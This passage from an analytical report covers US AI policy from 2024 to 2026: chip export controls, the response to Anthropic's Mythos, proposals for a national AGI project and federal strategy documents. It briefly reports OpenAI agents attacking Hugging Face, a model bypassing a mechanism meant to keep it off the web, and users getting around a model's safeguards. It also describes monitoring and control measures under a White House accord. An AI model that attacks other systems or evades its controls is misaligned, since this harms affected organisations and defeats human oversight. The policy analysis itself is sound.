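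Companies also lobbied against each other on chips. Buchanan agreed with Klein that AI firms wanted the export controls and chip firms didn't. The National (2025) reported that Anthropic, in an April 2025 policy letter, warned of smugglers hiding processors in fake baby bumps and packing them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia had better access to the president. *Trump caving on Nvidia H20 export curbs*, citing NPR, reports that the administration dropped plans to restrict the H20 in April 2025 after Jensen Huang paid $1 million for a seat at a Mar-a-Lago dinner. But the government restricted the chip that same month and reversed the decision in July, so the dinner doesn't clearly show that Huang influenced the policy.

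### Chip controls loosened while the essays circulated

The Trump administration loosened chip controls in 2025, whereas strong influence from the essays should have led to tighter ones. It dropped the Diffusion Rule in the month of Vance's interview, then agreed to sales of the H20 and later the H200. Twenty national security experts and five Democratic senators wrote to the commerce secretary to object to the H20 sales, but the government went ahead. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists the looser controls as one way events differed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

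This doesn't prove that officials ignored the essays. *Situational Awareness* describes a race with China, and a reader could skip the parts about security and conclude that America should build faster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Fortune that he feared accelerationists in Washington, including Sacks, would use the essay this way. An official might use it to argue for building faster and still want to sell chips to China.

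The administration had its own reasons for selling chips abroad, and they did not involve a date for AGI. Sriram Krishnan, who worked for Sacks, argued that American exports would deprive Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei of revenue. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) described the policy as focused on market share. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the administration thought that whatever was good for American companies was good for national security.

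Sacks considered the forecasts and rejected them. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints in full his August 2025 post on the failed takeoff predictions. In it, he pointed out that companies kept overtaking one another, which shouldn't happen in a rapid takeoff, and that their models were developing different strengths. He added that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and admitted that all of this could change.

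His observations were accurate, but they were weak evidence against *AI 2027*. The scenario puts the takeoff in 2027, so it also predicted that several companies would be competing closely in August 2025. The post would have been a better reply to someone who thought the takeoff had already begun. His point about objectives looked weaker after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Other sceptics were still making a similar case in February 2026, when Brookings published an article saying that AI progress had plateaued and that critics' objections to the chip sales depended on superintelligence being imminent.

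### How officials reacted to Mythos

Six weeks later Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) says that Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, questioned the heads of the main AI companies about security a week before the release. Three days after it, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in finance leaders to discuss the danger to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*

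*How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) gives the fullest account of Vance's reaction. After a White House briefing, he told AI chief executives on an April call that models like Mythos could be used against small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. "We all need to work together on this," he said.

Vance encountered both an essay and a demonstration, so his case allows a rough comparison of the two. In Paris in February 2025, he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By May he had read *AI 2027* but still expected fairly slow change, and there is no public sign that he changed any policy because of it. In 2026, soon after a briefing on what a model could already do, he was urging AI companies to act.

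The comparison is limited because Vance was worried about cybersecurity before Mythos, and the essay may have made him quicker to take the briefing seriously. The danger to banks and water plants also didn't depend on when AGI would arrive, so his alarm doesn't mean he had accepted the forecast he had doubted.

A demonstration has some advantages over an essay. It gives the government something to test. The National Security Agency was soon using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A demonstration also gives particular officials a problem that falls within their existing duties. Bessent, for example, is responsible for the stability of the banking system regardless of his views on AGI.

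Officials then made decisions they connected to the model. They opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, and they drafted an executive order under which the government would review advanced models before release. But in May Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap the draft, which angered Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), a summary of later Journal reporting. Wiles and Bessent got Trump to sign a weaker version. Sacks had by then given up his daily role in AI policy, but his personal access to the president still gave him considerable influence.

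The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic went further and took the company's new Claude Fable 5 offline for everyone within days of its release. The apparent trigger was a report that users could get around the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive had raised the report with the administration by phone, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) names Bessent as Amazon's point of contact. That decision can be connected to a specific warning about an existing model, but no one has shown a similar connection for an essay.

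McGuire, who favours strict controls and had reason to welcome a shift towards them, told Schneider that Mythos had caused "a sea change in Washington". The decisions of that spring support his claim for AI models but not for chips. In the same interview he complained that Canadians couldn't use the restricted models while China could still get the chips used to make them. Platformer predicted in May that the alarm would lead to a push for tighter chip controls. BIS did tighten them in November, but probably because of Megaspeed.

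Mythos did not change the president's public position either. In September Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that his senior officials had meanwhile been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face in July had added to their concern. By the end of September, Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in wanting faster AI development without government rules.

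### Records that would settle the question

Comparing drafts of the Diffusion Rule from before and after June 2024, when *Situational Awareness* was published, could help show whether the essay influenced the rule. It would be strong evidence of influence if officials added arguments or limits that closely follow the essay and discussed it in their emails. Unchanged drafts would suggest that it made little difference. Starting in January 2030, the public can request Biden's presidential records, though he could keep confidential advice closed until 2037. His administration also ran a simulation of an AI arms race with China, but the results are classified.

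For the Trump administration, the most useful documents would be the paper officials used to brief Vance on Mythos and the draft order that Sacks got scrapped. They would show whether officials relied on tests of the model, on forecasts of what would come next, or on both. Visitor logs and calendars could show whether Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo met the people who wrote the rules.

Interviewers could also learn more by asking officials what they expected from AI the month before they read an essay, what they were planning to do, and which part of the plan they then changed. Officials can easily say yes when asked only whether they read it. Vance has answered only that question, and Buchanan has explained why he expected powerful AI without saying which decisions would have been different if he hadn't.

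## Why have some called for a national AGI project?

Advocates of a national AGI project usually argue either that China might build AGI first or that private laboratories can't stop Chinese spies from stealing it. The first argument is much weaker if AGI is decades away. The second would still partly hold, because today's models are already worth stealing.

### The commission's proposal

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The proposal was the first of ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

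The commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts. It also wanted the secretary of defence to give a "DX rating" to the goods that AI development needs. Under US defence rules, a supplier must fill a DX-rated order before any order without that rating, including less urgent military ones. The project could therefore have received chips or power equipment ahead of customers who were already waiting.

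Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, as he said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had. He didn't describe a government takeover. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in May 2025 he estimated the cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over some years. That is far less than the $100 billion Aschenbrenner had in mind for a single training cluster, so the government would have been a large customer of the AI companies but not their main source of money.

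The commission's definition of AGI would have made success hard to judge. The commission described systems that match or exceed people in every area of thought, but added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. A system that only matched people would meet just the first part of the definition.

### The evidence that China was racing

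The USCC gave no date for AGI, and most of its evidence showed the United States ahead in AI. Its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, while China was having "mixed success". The chapter cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Alibaba's chairman had said that Chinese AI companies were at least two years behind American ones. Some analysts thought that two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4 by June 2024, more than a year after its release.

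One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, went further when the report came out, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US government.

The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence behind Helberg's claim and found none. In the commission's report of almost 800 pages, he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending the American project. The commission cited China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but Lovely pointed out that the plan's target was an AI industry worth a trillion yuan, which suggests ordinary industrial growth. He compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles,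 while the United States had dozens. Helberg didn't reply to Lovely's request for comment.

Lovely also found technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These reflect badly on the drafting but have little bearing on whether China was pursuing AGI. The missing evidence is more serious, though the commission receives classified briefings and can put what it learns in a classified annex, so the public report may not contain everything the commissioners knew.

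Kuiken's own explanation suggests that he wasn't relying on secret evidence, though. He told Axios in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its reasoning model, that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. This is the closest any commissioner came to answering Lovely. It is an argument for precaution, and its weakness is that no finding about China could count against it, since even if China looks behind, its best work may be hidden.

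The stakes then have to justify the size of the insurance. At a hearing on the report, Kuiken said that if China got to AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times (2024)). Anyone who accepts that and thinks AGI could arrive within a few years has a reason to fund a crash programme, but someone who expects AGI in 2060 could agree with Kuiken about surprises and still prefer to spend the money on intelligence and basic research.

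### A project built around security

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argued that the United States had no lead until it secured its laboratories. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI spent a year on the study and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory.

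If they are right, an American crash programme with poor security would also advance China's AI development. In their scenario, an American company gets noticeably close to superintelligence, and Chinese spies steal what China needs to reproduce the work. China then quietly sabotages the American company and gives the stolen technology to its own firms to finish.

A former OpenAI researcher guessed that companies don't protect themselves better because one that spent heavily on security would fall behind its competitors, while one with bad security could expect at most a light penalty from the government. This is a good argument for government action, but a rule that imposed the same security standard on every company would also solve the problem. Some companies may need more than a rule, since a RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) found that stopping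 well-resourced states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. Even then, the government could provide that help without running the companies.

Much of the evidence for the penetration claim comes from unnamed people, and the public version of the report has redactions. The publicly known cases are narrower than the claim. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and Chinese state-backed hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to access customers' cloud data. These cases show that China steals from American technology companies, and they make it likely that it has tried to steal from the AI laboratories too, but they don't show that it has succeeded at all of them.

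Harris and Harris want new data centres designed for security from the start, with fewer Chinese-made components. They want the project to disrupt rival programmes abroad and to have a chain of command, like the one for nuclear weapons, that stops any one person from controlling the technology. They leave open whether the state should own the laboratories or hire them.

They set no date for superintelligence and say it isn't guaranteed to come soon. They saw the matter as urgent because many people in Silicon Valley thought in April 2025 that AI was less than a year from automating most software engineering. If those people were right, the government might have had to start building a secure gigawatt-scale data centre within months. Their forecast was probably too early, since even the AI Futures Project's forecasters still thought in August 2026 that such an AI was more than a year away.

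Replacing Chinese components would take years, so if superintelligence came sooner, the project's designers would have to use hardware they distrusted. If it came later, they could avoid this problem, but much of the reason to hurry would also be gone. Spies could still steal models like Anthropic's Mythos and use them to break into networks, so better security at the laboratories would be worthwhile either way.

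### An Apollo programme instead

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept the idea of a very large national programme but reject the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They think the Manhattan Project is a bad model because it had one purpose, whereas AGI would be useful in almost every field. They call it "dangerous and misguided" to think of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that would bring victory just by existing.

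Their main worry about secrecy is that it would damage public trust. They argue that nuclear power has killed very few Americans, but the country built much less of it because people associated it with bombs and invisible radiation. A secret military AGI project could make the public distrust AI in the same way. It would also concentrate power in a few hands, and might provoke a race that China could win, since China is good at building power stations and other huge projects.

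Under their programme, the government would fund civilian applications of AI, such as health care, and help schools and small businesses use the technology. It would pay for research that companies neglect, including alternatives to today's methods, and for work on safety and security. It would also collect data on how experts solve problems, build more power plants, and use diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating.

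Chessen and Martell assume no date for AGI, and most of their programme doesn't depend on one. Teaching small businesses to use AI is useful even with today's models. Funding alternative methods would be more useful if AGI is late, because the most likely reason for a long delay is that current methods stall. If AGI came within two years, though, new reactors and school programmes would arrive too late to affect who built it. They would still help the country to use it, which Chessen and Martell consider the more important contest.

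### How large a training run could the government buy?

In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo could train a model with about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations by the end of 2027 (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). That is roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, and about two years ahead of the existing trend. Berg and Ho were not recommending or predicting such a project.

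The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US economic output at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA's share during Apollo reached 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho estimated how much computing a national AGI project could do with three years of spending at the Apollo level. They assumed that 80% of the money would go to hardware and that a dollar would buy 30% more computing each year. If the project ran all its chips for 100 days at 40% of their full speed, it could do about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. Spending at the Manhattan Project's level would buy half as much computing on the same assumptions.

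They checked the result a second way, by projecting Nvidia's sales and adding up the chips that would be in the United States. The total was equivalent to 27 million H100s, which could do about 3 × 10^29 operations if used together for 100 days.

The two methods agree because private companies were already on course to spend about as much on AI hardware as an Apollo-sized project would. Government money would therefore mostly replace private money. The government could contribute by pooling the companies' chips, which are split among competing laboratories. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and put it about a year ahead. But the government would have to persuade or force rival companies to give up their chips, a much bigger step than the contracts Kuiken described.

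Getting enough compute two years sooner might not bring AGI two years sooner. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, a larger training run may bring it no closer. Berg and Ho also warn that developers usually run smaller experiments before a big training run, which take time no matter how many chips are available. If the government launched the project because of a war over Taiwan, the supply of chips might stop.

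### Years to build against years left

Judging by past construction times, supplying power would be the slowest part of the project. Berg and Ho calculate that the pooled chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Plants of more than 3 gigawatts have taken about five years to build. They think the government could avoid most of this wait by claiming gas-fired plants already planned for 2027, or by using emergency powers to take electricity from existing plants.

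Waiting for Congress to fund the project would add to the delay. The US budget year starts on 1 October, so if Congress had accepted the commission's proposal at once, ordinary funding could have begun in October 2025. The project would then have been ready around the end of 2030 with the five-year wait for power, or could have been ready by the end of 2027 with Berg and Ho's shortcuts.

Staff could apply for security clearances during construction, and a top-secret clearance took roughly eight months at the time, so the wait would not have delayed the project. Eligibility would have been a bigger problem, because only US citizens can normally hold a clearance, and Harris and Harris say a large fraction of researchers at the leading laboratories are Chinese nationals. A secret project would have had to do without many of the people it needed.

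The made-up forecaster from earlier sees a 10% chance of AGI within two years and a 50% chance within six. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it reaches 20% after three years. For a project starting in late 2024, there would be a 20% chance that AGI arrived before the data centre opened if it opened at the end of 2027, and a 50% chance if it opened at the end of 2030. The forecaster should therefore care a great deal about how quickly the government can build.

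Starting early is also expensive. If chips improve by 30% a year, as Berg and Ho assume, a government that waited eight years could buy about eight times as much computing for the same money. Berg and Ho write off chips over four years, so the first chips of a project that opened at the end of 2027 would be worth little by the end of 2031, though its power plants would last much longer. A rush to buy chips therefore makes most sense if AGI is likely to arrive between about 2028 and 2031.

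By December 2026, the shortest AGI forecasts left too little time to fund a national project through the regular budget. A project that entered the next budget would get its first money in October 2027, and the AI Futures forecasters think it likely that an AI better at research than the best human team will exist by the end of that year. On their view, the government couldn't build a new project in time and would have to take control of existing data centres and laboratories. Congress can act much faster in an emergency, but approving a power plant wouldn't shorten its construction.

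### The Genesis Mission and the Pentagon's contracts

The government used the commission's comparison for a project with a different goal. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created the Genesis Mission and likened it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order required the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department had 270 days to demonstrate a first version on at least one problem.

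The order didn't make AGI a goal, and an executive order can't provide new money. A month later, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed agreements to take part. The mission therefore uses the companies' models and leaves them to compete to build better ones. It is closer to the civilian science in Chessen and Martell's plan than to the commission's race to AGI, and it would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

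The commission's priorities also shifted. In its next annual report, it called for an initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

Meanwhile, the Pentagon bought AI from private companies, awarding Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Together, the contracts are worth at most $800 million, less than a tenth of Kuiken's lowest estimate.

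Buying AI from private companies raised the question of who decides how the military may use it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still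 stood in mid-November.

Neither side's position in this dispute depends on when AGI arrives. An army that already relies on a model has reason to worry that the supplier might restrict its use, and the supplier has reason to worry about how the army is using it. A forecast that AGI is near makes the dispute more serious, because a company that might soon control a decisive weapon is a more alarming supplier than one that sells office software.

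### State control in late 2026

Besides restricting Anthropic's models, the government gave its views in late 2026 on who should run Nvidia. The company's board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" when it reinstated Jensen Huang, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

People in Washington had also begun discussing public ownership, though partly for a reason unrelated to China. Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) considered government stakes mainly as a way to spread the wealth that AI may create. A minority stake could do that while leaving the company to decide how to handle security and what to build, so it would do little for people who want the state in charge because they think AGI is close.

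People who expect AGI soon disagree about what the state should do. Aschenbrenner preferred a government project to the alternatives. Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks opposed a Manhattan Project-style push because they feared it would backfire. Amodei's plan for pacing AI development would give the state a large role as regulator but keep the laboratories privately owned.

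The appeals court's reasoning could push the debate towards more government control. Every developer can influence the models it trains, so the risk that the court accepted in Anthropic's case exists with any private supplier. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by insisting on copies that the supplier can't alter after delivery. This wouldn't protect it from anything the company had already trained into the model, so officials who worried about that would need some say over the training.

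## What do US strategy documents assume about the pace of AI?

None of the main US strategy documents from October 2024 to December 2026 commits the government to a date for AGI. Officials mostly wrote that AI would keep improving, and assigned agencies work on models that already existed or soon would. Congress came closest to addressing AGI timelines in December 2025, when it ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI and provide a forecast, but Congress made no forecast of its own.

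A forecast of AI progress is more likely to appear in a strategy than in an export rule, because BIS has to connect its rules to harms listed in a statute, while a president can put almost anything in a strategy. If a strategy contains no forecast, that is still weak evidence of what officials privately believed, since they may have put one in a classified annex or left it out to avoid sounding alarmist.

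President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) three months before he left office. Under President Trump, the White House published an AI Action Plan in July 2025 and, late that year, a National Security Strategy covering all of foreign and defence policy. The intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment each spring. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyber defence. In September he signed another that renamed AI "Super Intelligence", and six companies signed a safety accord with him the same day.

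| Document | What it expects of AI | By when | What it orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | More powerful and more general models | No date | Tests of new models, hiring, faster permits for data centres |
| Threat assessments, 2025 and 2026 | A Chinese attempt to take the lead in AI | 2030, China's own target | Nothing |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Effects like those of an industrial revolution; new cyber and weapons risks | Risks "in the near future", otherwise no date | Less regulation, more data centres and power, tests of leading models |
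| National Security Strategy, late 2025 | AI that helps decide future military power | No date | Research in general terms |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026, section 1535 | AGI as a possibility | No date | A Pentagon committee, with a report due in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Models with advanced cyber abilities | Treated as a present problem | Cyber defence, a classified test, voluntary early access for the government |
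| Executive Order 14434, September 2026 | No new ability | No date | A new name, and a proposed definition within 60 days |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No new ability | No date | Voluntary controls and audits |

### Continued progress as the working assumption

Biden's staff gave the fullest explanation of why they expected progress to continue. They wrote that nobody could predict technological change with certainty, but that the causes of recent progress showed "little sign of abating". The causes they listed were better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest and larger training datasets. They concluded that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose".

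This is a scaling forecast, like the one behind the 2022 chip controls, and it doesn't specify a level of ability or a year. Data, one of the four factors it relies on, was already open to question because Aschenbrenner had warned of a shortage four months earlier.

The memorandum's urgency comes mostly from concern about competitors. Biden's staff warned that rivals "may soon" spend more on AI research than American developers could match without government help. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could share that worry, because losing the lead in an important technology is damaging long before AGI arrives.

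The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It also compares AI's likely effects to an industrial revolution, which would make the technology transformative AI, but doesn't say when to expect them. This kind of race doesn't depend on a date for AGI, because countries can compete for customers and standards whether AGI arrives in 2027 or never.

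Much of the plan aimed to help American companies build faster. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House later summed it up as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations". Trump made a similar argument in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order targeting state AI laws. He wrote that leadership in AI would promote American security and "dominance across many domains", but again did not forecast what AI would be able to do.

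AI has a smaller place in the National Security Strategy. The strategy lists it with quantum computing and autonomous systems as technologies that will decide the future of military power, and with biotechnology and quantum computing as fields where American standards should lead. If the White House had expected AGI before the end of Trump's term, it would probably have discussed AI at greater length. But the strategy is a short political document that covers most other technologies just as briefly.

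### Years and deadlines that are not forecasts

The year 2030 appears in the US threat assessments as China's own target, not as an American forecast. In March 2025 the intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. In 2026 they again gave that year for China's ambition. The date in the 2022 chip rule is also China's own target.

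More specifically, the agencies thought in 2025 that the Chinese military would probably use language models to spread fake news, imitate people online and support cyberattacks, none of which requires AGI. The assessments also cover foreign threats, so they would be unlikely to include a prediction about AGI built in the United States.

Biden's memorandum gave agencies 180 days to start testing leading models and 540 days, until April 2026, to write guidance on the risks of biological research done on computers. The schedule probably reflects how quickly agencies can do this work rather than when the administration expected AGI, although eighteen months is a long wait for safety guidance if AGI may be two years away. All deadlines of 90 days or more also fell after Biden left office, so his own staff could not enforce them.

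Ben Buchanan and Jake Sullivan, who both worked in the White House at the time, have since said they took seriously the possibility that very powerful AI would arrive within a few years. But the public text of the memorandum doesn't give a date. When Sullivan presented it, he said the government had to be ready for the full range of where AI might be over the following years, which is a reason to leave out a date even if one has a best guess.

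### Orders that depend on what a model can do

Officials can decide in advance which abilities would worry them and test for those, instead of planning around a year. Biden's memorandum did this by directing the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to examine at least two leading models before their release, if the companies agreed. The institute would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, carry out malicious acts by themselves, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The last check is close to testing for recursive self-improvement.

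The memorandum gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and gave the Department of Energy the same deadline for tests of nuclear and radiological risks. These orders make sense on almost any timeline, because the tests would help the government detect rapid improvement early and would waste little money if models improved slowly.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan kept the idea of testing and warned that the most powerful systems might create new risks "in the near future" through cyberattacks and help with weapons. This is the closest the plan comes to a timed prediction. About nine months later, Mythos bore out the cyberattack warning.

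Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, after the alarm over Mythos. He gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The head of the NSA decides which models qualify. A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models, though the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by letter that month.

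Officials who use a threshold don't have to agree on dates, but a threshold works only if someone measures the right ability in time. The test in the June order covers cyber abilities, and the government gets early access only to models planned for release. A company could build a model that is exceptionally good at AI research and use it internally to build the next one without ever triggering that access. This gap matters more to people with short timelines, because they expect much of the important progress to happen inside companies.

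### "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI

Trump proposed a new name for artificial intelligence at the United Nations in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to use the name in letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

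The order only changes AI's name in legal terms, though its title suggests that a new era of AI has begun. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants also keep the old name until somebody changes them.

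*Trump Renames AI 'Super Intelligence' in New Executive Order* (Williams, 2026) reports the order's claim that AI increasingly does more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. This claim describes current systems, and many people who doubt that AGI is near would agree with it.

Before the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the name was already a term of art. The new usage therefore makes American documents harder to interpret. On 4 October, for example, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with JD Vance and Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A year earlier, that name would have suggested that the government was preparing for machines smarter than people, but after the order it may mean only that the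 group deals with AI.

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to the existing definition of AI. Kratsios doesn't seem to have published a definition by 5 December, although he could have sent one to the president privately. On 28 November, Trump criticised a Fox News journalist for saying "artificial intelligence". The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), reported that he said the new term would become mandatory in the United States. His order binds only federal agencies, and he has asked Congress to write the name into law.

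The definition could matter more than the name. If Kratsios proposes the present definition under a new label, the law will cover the same systems it does now. If his definition requires a system to outperform people, the government will have its first legal standard for something like superintelligence, but ordinary AI could fall outside laws that now cover it. Wiley expects any change to affect the laws behind federal AI research and technical standards. Kratsios gave few clues about his plans in a September speech to the UN Security Council, which covered economic growth, testing and the dangers of new international rules.

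### What the companies promised in the White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with five chief executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that the signatories agreed companies should have. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including any abilities that bear on cyberattacks or on biological and chemical threats, and should prevent the models from breaking into other systems. A separate internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive all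 the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force, though the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices and that the leading laboratories' safeguards don't always work. For example, the model behind the Hugging Face attack had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

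The accord contains no forecasts. Its duties apply to leading models whatever they can do, and no new duty begins when AI reaches a stated level. This probably made it easier for both Amodei and Trump to sign, since they disagreed about how dangerous AI might soon become. The two sides still disagreed about what should follow: Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

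### Preparing for an early date without assuming one

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND showed how to plan for AGI without predicting when it will come. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, they call its emergence plausible but its pace deeply uncertain. They therefore start from what could go wrong:

- A country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to strike back.
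- AGI might shift the balance of power more broadly, by changing how economies and armies work.
- People without expert training might become able to make weapons of mass destruction.
- AI systems might act as agents in their own right, outside human control.
- Countries might become less secure during the pursuit of AGI, for example because one attacks early out of fear of another's progress.

Officials can test a proposal against all five problems. Mitre and Predd warn that progress on one problem can undermine progress on another. For example, a secret crash programme might reduce the chance that another country gets a wonder weapon first, but it could also frighten that country into acting sooner. Such conflicts are hard to notice when the debate is only about whether AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2035.

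The problems may also arise at different times, and before AGI. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the government faced a small version of AI acting outside human control, although those agents were not AGI. A plan set to begin a year before the expected date of AGI would not yet have been in effect.

Congress took a similar approach in section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee has to study where advanced AI is heading, which technologies could lead to AGI, and how far rivals have got towards it. It also has to propose how the Pentagon should adopt and control such systems.

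The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the committee is set to close at the end of that year. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, the committee would close just as its work became most urgent, though Congress could extend it.

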